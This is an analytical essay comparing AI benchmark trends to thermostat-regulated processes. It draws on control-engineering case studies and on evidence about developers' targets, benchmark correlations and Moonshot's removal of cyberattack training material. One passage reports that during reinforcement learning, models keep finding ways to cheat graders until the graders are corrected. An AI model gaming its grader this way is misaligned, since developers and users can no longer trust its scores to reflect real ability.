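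Real plants also contain many connected loops. The liquid from one tank may flow into another, and a drop in steam pressure may affect both. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts, 2017) shows that an unmeasured influence on both a lever and a result can bias the direct method but not the two-stage method. However, the two-stage method requires that the reference changes not reach the result by any route the engineer has left out.

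Deliberate changes don't have to disrupt normal operation much. Gustavsson and colleagues describe two experiments that measured how a 255,000-ton supertanker in the Indian Ocean turned in response to its rudder. In one, which lasted 78 minutes, no controller corrected the course. In the other, which lasted 59 minutes, a controller steered the ship while the experimenters added rudder movements. The variance of the heading was only about a quarter as large with the controller, but the two experiments gave similar models with about the same accuracy.

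A controller can even make it easier to learn about a process. If a plant can tolerate only limited variation, Gustavsson and colleagues recommend using feedback to remove as much natural variation as possible, then adding deliberate changes up to the limit. Some processes can't be studied without a controller. In a laboratory experiment, a metal ball would have rolled off its tilting bar without one, so the researchers kept the controller running and varied its reference. Twenty seconds of data were enough to recover the known physics of a rolling ball over a wide range of frequencies.

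### When the thermometer reads too high

All this assumes that the thermometer is accurate. Suppose it reads b degrees too high, and the controller has integral action, which keeps adjusting the valve until the display shows the reference. The true temperature is then b degrees below the reference. For example, if the reference is 80 °C and the thermometer reads 4 degrees too high, the display shows 80 °C while the tank is at 76 °C.

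The controller also hides a thermometer error that grows over time. If the error grows by 1 degree a month in a tank without a controller, the display rises by 1 degree a month, and someone will probably notice. With the controller running, the display stays at 80 °C while the tank cools by 1 degree a month. A controller without integral action also hides most of the error. In the tank with g = 2 and c = 3, if the thermometer reads 3.5 degrees too high, the display rises by only 0.5 degrees while the tank cools by 3.

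Score inflation could stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a developer wants its benchmark score to rise by 10 points with each release, and does less work on capability once it expects to reach that goal. If inflation starts to add 3 points per release, the score still rises by 10 as planned, but only 7 of those points come from improved capability. If the developer had kept up its work on capability, the score would have risen by 13, and the sudden acceleration might have made people suspicious.

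The methods for estimating g don't reveal a constant error in the thermometer. They depend on how quantities vary together, and adding the same 4 degrees to every reading doesn't change how they vary. An engineer could estimate the effect of the steam perfectly and still not know that the tank was too cold.

The valve will be 2 points less open than it should be, which is a clue, but warm ingredients would have the same effect. A second thermometer that the controller doesn't use is a better check. It would read 76 °C, because the controller corrects only the deviations that its own thermometer measures. Van den Hof and colleagues use additional measurements to remove the effects of random sensor noise, assuming that different sensors' errors are unrelated. Similarly, a second thermometer can reveal a constant error only if it doesn't share that error. If the same factory had miscalibrated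 both thermometers by the same amount, their readings would agree.

### Disturbances that arrive before the controller can respond

Every controller needs time to take effect, and until then the process behaves the same however good the controller is. In the earlier example, steam takes an extra minute to reach the tank. If a disturbance suddenly makes the tank 1 degree too warm, the controller responds at once, but its response affects the temperature only two minutes later. The table shows the gap between the temperature and its target over time, in degrees, assuming that no other disturbance arrives. The last column gives the variance of the temperature when a new disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 degree arrives every minute.

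| Controller | At once | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 5.26 |
| Gain 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 2.38 |
| Gain 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 2.29 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.81 |

The entries for the first two moments are the same in every row, so even a perfect controller would leave a variance of 1² + 0.9², or 1.81. Dividing this minimum by the actual variance gives an index of a controller's performance. The controller with a gain of 3 scores 1.81/2.29, or 79%, and the one with a gain of 1 scores 76%.

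*Assessment of control loop performance* (Harris, 1989) showed that engineers can estimate this minimum from routine records of the result alone, without varying the reference or switching controllers. They fit a model of how each reading depends on earlier ones, use it to work out how the effect of a typical disturbance dies away, and keep only the part of that effect that falls within the delay. Harris demonstrated the method on data from a pilot plant and from normal production.

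The engineer must know the delay, as Dumont, Kammer and colleagues note in *Control System Performance Monitoring*. An engineer who thought the steam took a minute longer than it does would treat the 0.61 in the second row as unavoidable and give that controller 92% instead of 76%. The index also doesn't show what caused the disturbances or how strongly the valve works. But the first moments after a disturbance show how the process behaves before the controller affects it. For an AI developer, the equivalent period would run from a research setback to the first model whose training could compensate for it.

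### Watching the valve as well as the temperature

Compensating for a fault can delay its repair. In 1988 the process-control researcher John MacGregor compared automatic controllers to "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) compares two traditionally separate ways for factories to keep quality steady. Process monitoring looks for unusual results so that someone can find and remove the cause, while automatic control adjusts the process to cancel the effect. If the control works well, the results may never look unusual, so the monitoring has to include the controller's adjustments.

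Suppose a tank has to stay 60 degrees warmer than its surroundings. Each percentage point of valve opening normally adds 2 degrees, so the valve is 30% open. Over the years, scale builds up on the heating pipes and makes the steam less effective. When each point adds only 1 degree, the valve is 60% open, and at 0.6 degrees it is fully open. The steam has then lost 70% of its effect, but integral action has kept the temperature the same. If the effect falls to 0.5 degrees per point, the tank cools by 10 degrees. A chart of the valve opening would have shown the fault years before the thermometer, which shows it only after the valve has reached its limit.

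An engineer who sees the valve opening further than before knows that something has changed and still has time to investigate. The valve's position alone is not enough to identify the cause, because scale, colder ingredients and a thermometer that reads too low would all make it open further.

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes how this worked at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in five reactors. The plant tried to keep the resin's viscosity, or thickness, at 100 units by adjusting the amount of catalyst in each batch, which was normally 50 gallons. (Both figures are in coded units.) Operators changed the amount by one gallon at a time when a chart showed viscosity had moved too far from target. They assumed each extra gallon raised viscosity by about 0.75 units.

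Vander Wiel and colleagues collected records of about 450 batches from the spring of 1988 and modelled one of the reactors. They estimated that an extra gallon raised viscosity by 1.09 units, with a standard error of 0.22. After analysing several more sets of data from that year, they settled on 1.5, twice the operators' figure of 0.75. If 1.5 is right, someone using the operators' figure to correct a shortfall of 3 units would add 4 gallons and raise viscosity by 6 units, leaving it 3 units too high.

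Unlike the imaginary tank's records, these records could be used to estimate the catalyst's effect, probably because the amount of catalyst did not follow viscosity exactly. Operators changed it only in steps, sometimes overrode the usual procedure, and switched between products with targets of 97, 100 and 103 units. The model also implied that laboratory measurements of viscosity had a standard error of 1.22 units, close to the 1.2 found by an independent study of the laboratory.

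Vander Wiel and colleagues used the same model to calculate what viscosity would have been if every batch had received 50 gallons. For example, if a batch with 54 gallons has a viscosity of 100, the extra 4 gallons account for 6 units, so with 50 gallons it would have been 94. For the reactor they studied, the recalculated viscosity dropped sharply from batch 84 onwards. A chart of the recalculated values shows the disturbance without the operators' compensation, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the lever's effect. With the old figure of 0.75, the same batch would have been recalculated as 97, and the disturbance would have looked half as large.

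Delay mattered at this plant too, because the laboratory sometimes returned the latest result too late for the next batch. Vander Wiel and colleagues' first estimates imply that even perfect adjustment would leave a standard deviation of about 2.8 units when the latest result is available and 3.4 when it is not. They therefore recommend adjusting the process for variation that staff can predict, while monitoring the whole system for changes they did not expect.

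### What an outside observer of AI lacks

If an AI developer regulated its benchmark scores, an outsider would struggle to use most of these methods. The indirect method requires knowing the controller's rule, but developers don't publish how strongly they respond to a disappointing score. The two-stage method works without the rule but requires records of the reference and the lever, which here would be the company's internal targets and its spending on targeted training. Charting the lever also requires the spending records, and outsiders have only partial data on effort and cost.

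Repeated data are also scarce. The tank example needed 67 independent trials even with large changes to the reference, but a company releases only a few major models a year, and outsiders can't change its targets. A new rival or a change of management might make a developer respond more strongly to its scores, which resembles switching between controllers. But the switching method assumes that the process stays the same, while AI research methods keep changing.

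Developers are much better placed because they know their own targets and what they spent to reach them, and they can run controlled training experiments, at least on small models.

An outsider can still check for inflated scores by giving the finished model a fresh test that the developer could not use to guide its work, much as an engineer can check a controlled temperature with a second thermometer. The outsider needs access to the model but doesn't need to know the developer's rule, targets or spending. One such test can reveal inflation even when every published score is on target, provided that it doesn't share the published benchmarks' flaws.

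## Whether AI benchmark scores are really regulated

Someone designed and installed the controller on a factory's tank. Nobody has installed one for AI benchmark scores, so anyone who applies the thermostat comparison to AI has to show that developers behave like a thermostat. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers observe the scores while they can still act on them.
2. They compare the scores with a reference.
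3. They have levers strong and fast enough to close a gap.
4. Those levers work through different causes, such as general research, targeted training and the choice of what to publish.

If all four premises hold, a steady trend doesn't show which cause is producing it, and it can stay steady while one cause replaces another. Without a reference, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the score alone doesn't reveal the mix of causes, because a developer with several ways to raise a score can reach the same score through different combinations of them. A slowdown in any one cause will then still slow the trend. The reference is also the hardest premise to defend.

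### What developers watch and what they can change

Developers watch public benchmarks, and Nvidia used them to choose between versions of its Nemotron models. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that before a release, researchers may think, "I want the evals to look great," and then look for reinforcement learning that would help with those tests. Sutskever thinks people do this "inadvertently", and that it could partly explain why models do better on tests than in real work. His account is an informed guess about the whole field rather than a description of one company's records.

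Some measures are harder for developers to track during training. METR runs its own time-horizon tests, and Epoch AI calculates the ECI from scores that mostly appear when a model is released. A developer can't adjust its training in response to a score it sees only after release. But it may not need that score, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so it could estimate the rest fairly well from the benchmarks it does track.

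The fastest way to raise benchmark scores is to choose which model's result to report for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A team can do this in days, but it doesn't help customers, and the Llama 4 launch still disappointed.

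Targeted training is slower and probably stronger. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the market for reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces where models practise tasks and a grader scores the results. Some are code projects with a bug to fix, much like the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so buying 5,000 of them, ten times the number in SWE-bench Verified, would cost $1 million to $10 million. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, which would add $12 million. The total is about 0.1% of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

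How much developers spend on environments is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture-capital firm, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though it expected rapid growth. Barber and Denain point out that computing costs far exceed even the larger figure. A small environment budget could still have a large effect on benchmark scores, since much of the computing budget may go to training on these tasks.

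Speed and reach are more serious limits. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that graders need many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat, and that quality control holds back expansion. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at a task, because it works by strengthening successful attempts. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Targeted training can make occasional success reliable, but it can't easily supply an ability the model lacks altogether. If general research stopped producing those first successes, targeted training would eventually reach its limit.

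The levers also seem to work through different causes. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimated which kind of training offers the most improvement on each item in a set of benchmarks. For half of the items it was supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples. For a third it was reinforcement learning, and for only 14% it was pretraining, the first and most general stage. So two developers could report the same rise in scores after doing quite different work. One objection is that all of these methods depend on money and computing power, so they may share a deeper cause. Knowing that would help a forecaster predict whether progress will continue, but not whether it will carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

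To test whether developers favour particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight developers had published a score and once from the others. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report or publish scores selectively. This is some evidence against large and widespread score inflation, but the test is crude because a single published score puts a benchmark in the first group, and benchmarks in the second group tend to be newer and harder. The result is also weak evidence about regulation, because an intervention that improved real capability would raise scores in both groups.

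### The highest score or a target score

Comparing AI developers to a thermostat looks wrong if they simply want the highest score they can get. A thermostat turns the heating down when the room is warm enough, but developers don't seem to have a score at which they would stop trying, and it is hard to imagine a developer cancelling its other projects because of a breakthrough.

A developer that only maximises its score would indeed hide much less of a slowdown in general research. In the invented example from earlier, targeted effort could add at most 6 points per release, and a maximiser would always use all 6. If general research's contribution then fell from 8 points to 2, the score's rise would fall by the full 6 points, from 14 to 8. Under the same cap, the rise for a developer with a target of 10 points and a gain of 9 would fall by only 1.8 points, from 9.8 to 8.

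A maximiser might also move money from general research to targeted effort when research slows down. Suppose the rise per release is

rise = 8√x + 6√(1 − x)

where x is the share of the budget that goes to general research, and the square roots give diminishing returns. The best choice of x is 64%. General research then contributes 6.4 points and targeted effort 3.6, for a total of 10. If general research becomes half as productive, so that the 8 becomes a 4, the best share drops to 31%. General research now contributes 2.2 points and targeted effort 5.0, for a total of 7.2. With the old budget the total would have been 6.8, so moving the money recovers only 0.4 of the 3.2 points lost. Anyone watching the scores would notice the slowdown, though they would underestimate how far the mix had changed.

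The objection loses some of its force if extra points are worth less beyond a certain level. Let r be the rise a company needs, y the rise it gets, d the contribution of general research and u that of targeted effort, so that y = u + d. Suppose the company loses customers in proportion to the square of any shortfall, and that targeted effort gets steadily more expensive. It then chooses u to minimise

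(r − y)² + u²/k

where a larger k means cheaper effort. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero, so −2(r − y) + 2u/k = 0, which gives

u = k(r − y)

This is the same rule as the thermostat's, with k as the gain. The company compensates for setbacks as a thermostat does, even though it is only trying to do as well as it can. If every extra point were worth the same regardless of the company's current score, its best level of effort would be constant and it would not compensate. So the objection depends on whether there is a score above which developers gain much less from further improvement.

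There are several candidates for such a level, and they predict different trends.

| What the developer aims for | Response to a research setback | Expected trend |
|---|---|---|
| The highest possible score | None, or a modest shift of budget | Slows almost as much as research does |
| A rival's score | Works harder until it catches up | Companies stay close together, but the frontier can speed up or slow down |
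| An internal bar for release | Keeps working on the model until it clears the bar | Steps of similar size, further apart in time |
| A planned schedule | Uses other levers to stay on the planned path | A straight line over time, until the levers reach their limits |
| A safety threshold that the model must stay below | None, since the setback keeps the score down anyway | One dangerous skill levels off just below the threshold while other scores rise |

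The best evidence is for rivalry. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spent billions after OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work after Llama 4 and invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI. Musk agreed to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some engineers at Musk's SpaceX had been slow to adopt xAI's Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Both companies increased their efforts in response to falling behind. But they had fallen behind in products as much as in benchmark scores, and a leader with no one to catch up with might behave differently.

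Matching a rival also regulates the gap between companies' scores rather than the best score overall. The best score could still rise smoothly if companies kept overtaking each other by small margins. For example, ten record-setting releases a year, each 1.4 points above the previous best, would produce the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, though this arithmetic isn't evidence that companies are overtaking each other this way.

 

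Evidence for the other references is weaker. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. But that goal is an ability rather than a series of scores, and a single distant date doesn't set the pace of progress before it. A bar for release would hide setbacks in a plot of scores by release, but a plot by date would show them as longer gaps between releases. A safety threshold could make a skill look hard to improve when the developer was holding it down, though the developer might instead add safeguards and let the score rise.

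### Release timing as a lever

Developers can change the public trend just by choosing when to release models they already have. Imagine that the best public model scores 160 on the ECI, one company has a private model that scores 200, and all its rivals have stopped competing. If the company releases the model after six months, the frontier stays flat until then and jumps 40 points in a day. If it instead releases a hundred versions over those six months, each 0.4 points better than the last, the frontier climbs steadily. After three months, an observer would see no progress in the first case and a 20-point gain in the second. By the end, there would be one new record in the first case and a hundred in the second.

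A company could use such a stock of unreleased progress to smooth its record by holding back part of a breakthrough and releasing it when research was going badly. But this can only delay the release of progress, and it stops working once the stock runs out. Holding a model back also gives rivals time to overtake the company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing. A delay like that can move a point on the chart by half a year, but it can't hide a slowdown that lasts several years.

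### Moore's law and its researchers

The chip industry had a much more explicit reference in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel, which Gordon Moore co-founded, could keep to that pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation.

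Keeping up the steady pace took more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that they divided total research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. Other ways of counting across the industry gave increases of between 8 and 26 times. A chart of transistor counts would not have shown this increase, so someone who took its straight line as evidence that chip research was as productive as ever would have been wrong by a factor of about 18.

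Research budgets might have grown simply because chip sales did, so rising effort doesn't prove that anyone was regulating the trend. Bloom and colleagues did not test whether companies spent more when they fell behind the expected pace, which would be evidence of regulation. They suggest that the rapid growth in research may itself have made each new doubling harder, by using up the easier ideas.

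Moore's law was also less steady than people often assume. Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant rate of doubling instead of estimating it. Mollick (2006) showed that people had revised the law to fit events. In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to about every two years. His 1975 graph left out chips from 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line, because none of them came close to what was technically possible. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without that context, which made progress look uninterrupted. The pace did become more regular from the late 1970s, and Mollick gives foreign competition a critical role in maintaining it. This fits the view that companies measured themselves against a rival's progress at least as well as the view that they measured themselves against a roadmap.

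Many charts of AI progress make a similar selection by including only models that set a new record, which leaves out disappointing releases. An industry can also give up a shared target. *The chips are down for Moore's law*, a February 2016 article in Nature, reported that the chip industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. AI developers have no comparable industry-wide roadmap, so a planned schedule is a weaker explanation for their trends than for those in chips.

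### The acceleration around 2024

A tightly regulated trend should not suddenly speed up, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. The three were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and compared how well the curves predicted later results. A pair of straight lines fitted the three accelerating measures best, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact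 growth rate is uncertain.

Release timing and the choice of models don't seem to explain the result. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a value for every day, drawing straight lines between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. It also ran the analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The broad conclusions stayed the same in both cases.

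The break is strong evidence that developers do not tightly regulate scores around a fixed reference. A developer aiming for 10 points per release would cut back targeted effort as general research sped up, so its gains could double to 20 points only after that effort had stopped completely. It is far more plausible that developers welcomed the new method and kept their other efforts going, as they would if they were maximising scores. A moving reference could also produce the break, because rivals had a higher score to match once OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model.

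The pattern of acceleration fits the idea that developers steer progress, but it could also arise without a reference. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted and where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A developer that simply maximised performance would also focus its training on programming and mathematics, because reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check.

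The WeirdML result is also weak evidence by itself, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. If models come out at a constant rate, halving the length of a baseline makes its slope nearly three times as uncertain, so a real acceleration could easily go unnoticed. The other three measures are not fully independent, because they cover similar subjects. Many harder tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, so part of the break may come from a change in the tests.

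Companies could still regulate their scores more loosely, especially if they are trying to catch up with a leader. With a gain of 1, half of any change in research would show up in a developer's scores. A breakthrough would still speed up the trend and a setback would still slow it, but a forecaster who estimated the size of either from the scores would get half the true figure.

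## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Developers track dozens of benchmarks, and a new model usually improves on most of them. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Perhaps a single general ability raises every score, or perhaps developers work on each skill separately and make sure they all improve. The difference matters most for tasks that no developer is working on, since models will probably improve on those only if the ability is general.

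### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If two benchmarks rank five models identically, except that the model in third place on one comes first on the other, the rank correlation is 0.7. Epoch AI used ranks because scores flatten out near a benchmark's ceiling.

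Subject matter makes surprisingly little difference to how closely scores correlate. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Individual correlations are uncertain, though, because some pairs had only five models in common.

Principal component analysis is a way to study all the benchmarks together. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model's value on it is close to an average of its scores.

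Half is a lot for so many benchmarks. If n benchmarks all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With 30 unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for 1/30 of the variance, or about 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would account for 52%. The same correlation would give 60% with only five benchmarks, so smaller collections tend to produce larger shares. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is. But the broad pattern also appears in other data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

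Much of the correlation can come from comparing models released years apart. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by 10 points a year, while scores for models of the same age vary independently on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation between the two scores is 0.82 among models spread evenly over six years but only 0.12 among models from a single year, because the two skills are connected only by their improvement over time.

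*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date therefore tends to be unusually good at programming too.

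But models released at the same time also differ in size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for size. The scores could then rise together because size itself makes a model better at everything, or because a company that pays for a larger model can probably also afford more training material for each skill.

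### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

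Psychologists have had a similar argument for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. Krakauer describes later theories in which the same correlations arise because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or because abilities help each other develop. AI benchmark scores might also rise together because developers see the results and work to raise them, which doesn't happen in human testing.

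The contingent world is like a building where every room has its own heater and thermostat. If the caretaker raises all the settings each morning, the rooms warm up together, and someone reading only the thermometers might think one large boiler heats them all. The caretaker's setting is a moving reference, like the one in Kennaway's second simulation, except that several controllers follow it.

The earlier thermostat equation shows how strong this effect can be. Let yᵢ be a model's level in skill i, r the level that its developer wants in every skill, and dᵢ the level the skill would reach without any work aimed at it. With a gain of k,

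yᵢ = (kr + dᵢ)/(1 + k)

Suppose the dᵢ are unrelated to each other and to r, as in the contingent world, and that r varies as much between models as each dᵢ does. The covariance between two skills is then k²·var(r)/(1 + k)², and the variance of each skill is (k² + 1)·var(r)/(1 + k)². Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of

k²/(k² + 1)

With a gain of 9, unrelated skills have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.5 with a gain of 1 and 0.73 with a gain of about 1.6. Developers therefore don't have to regulate their scores tightly to produce correlations like Epoch AI's.

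Benchmark scores may rise together even if developers aren't aiming for a particular rate of progress. If every company's budget grows and each divides its budget among the same skills, all the scores will rise, even if each company simply wants the highest scores it can get. This explanation depends on how budgets happen to grow and be spent, and it is easier to defend than the claim that developers hold progress to a chosen path.

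Recent training methods fit either explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once, followed by gains in every domain. Each domain may have improved because of its own training or training in the others, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Evidence for separate work

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent explanation. It gives positive weights to tests of agents that use computers and carry out office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI interprets this as a result of Anthropic focusing on agentic coding without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, so its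 models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

This is enough to reject the strictest version of the deep world, in which a developer can only improve everything together. It isn't strong evidence against a large general ability with some specialisation on top, because the second component was much smaller than the first and only borderline significant.

Epoch AI considers developers' purchases of specialised training tasks stronger evidence. If work on one skill improved all the others, developers would have less reason to buy simulated workplaces for each industry. But a company might buy varied tasks because variety helps a model generalise, so the spending doesn't show how much training on each task improves other skills.

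### Evidence for generalisation

Epoch AI tests models on a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game and keeps the game's identity secret. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) explains that a program plays random games, stops partway through, and keeps 100 positions that have a single best next move, which the model has to find. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems have got better at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that developers trained them on the game. This suggests that separate work is not the whole explanation for scores rising together.

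Some general skill must be improving, unless developers happen to train on this game. That skill could be fairly narrow, such as searching through possible moves, which practice on chess or logic puzzles would also build. A more varied test is a long board game that combines building a deck of cards with turn-by-turn tactics. Early models scored well below human experts, but since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has observed average scores above the median human's. The board game has been publicly named, so a developer could prepare for it.

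In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original program, read its documentation and look at some test examples, but their version must pass hidden tests. They rebuild each program in a common language, generally Go, and in Ada, which has much less training material. Epoch AI reports that they do nearly as well in Ada as in the common language. The gap should be wide if every language needed its own large supply of training material.

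However, most of the work is the same in both languages. The model has to find out what the program does, plan a structure and track down mistakes before the choice of language matters. Models have probably also seen the original programs' source code during training, although they rebuilt several for which a check found no sign of memorisation.

Developers may also have worked on rare languages separately. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* describes improvements in languages such as COBOL and Fortran. OpenAI says this work was guided by feedback from developers and business customers, who found that coding models often struggled with such languages. It built a test in which models write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. This fits the contingent explanation, in which customers complain about a weak skill and the developer measures and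 improves it. OpenAI published its account in October 2026, two months after Epoch AI reported the small gap, so it is unclear how much this work contributed to that result.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best way to find out whether a skill needs its own training is to leave that training out. Moonshot did something close to this in October 2026. It planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. It also tested a version trained with that material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

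| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81.0% |

The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot had traced the growth of this skill to security material in two stages of training. It removed the material from both but kept general coding tasks.

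Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so it clearly helped. But the released model still scored 47.7 points above K3, compared with 57.2 for the version with the material, so 83% of the improvement in percentage points remained. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, where points near the ceiling count for more, about 73% remained.

Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the removed material. We would expect this if the deep explanation were right, but the result is only modest evidence for it because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it will do in unusual cases and debugging the attack. Moonshot kept general coding tasks, which train all of these skills. The experiment suggests that ability carries over from coding to hacking, but it is not evidence that ability carries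 over from less related fields such as law.

Another complication is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the released model could still draw on anything K3 had already learned about security. The new training may have taught it to use that knowledge better. Coding and hacking skills also don't always go together. K3 was strong at coding but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A cleaner experiment would start from an untrained model and remove both coding and security material from its training data. If hacking still improved as the model learned mathematics, law and biology, the case for a single general ability would be much stronger.

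### Two developers with identical scores

Two hypothetical companies each have a model that scored 40% on coding, mathematics and biology last year and scores 60% on all three now. Company A found a better general training method, which would have raised all three scores by itself. Company B made no such discovery and bought separate training material for each subject. Company A bought the same material out of caution, although this added very little to its scores, so the two companies have identical scores and identical purchases.

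Now suppose that each company trains its model again without the biology material and changes nothing else.

| Biology score | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40% | 40% |
| Now | 60% | 60% |
| Now, without biology material | 58% | 40% |

This intervention distinguishes the companies because 90% of Company A's gain in biology remains and none of Company B's does. The experiment works only if neither company compensates during it. If Company B noticed the weak biology score and bought chemistry and medical material instead, the score might recover, and Company B would look like Company A.

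Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, by adding training in one area and testing another. Moonshot did this with an earlier model, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised scores on two text benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. This is better evidence of transfer than any correlation between finished models, although part of the gain might come from practice at answering exam-style questions. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with short stories brought no clear gain on detective puzzles. Transfer seems to depend a great deal on which skills are involved.

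### Tasks nobody trains on

Many useful tasks will never have a benchmark or a training programme, perhaps because too few customers want them or because nobody can grade the results cheaply. In the deep world, models should get better at these tasks as their general scores rise, whereas in the contingent world they should barely improve until someone pays for the training. A rising ECI in the contingent world would therefore be evidence of progress mainly on the skills developers chose to train.

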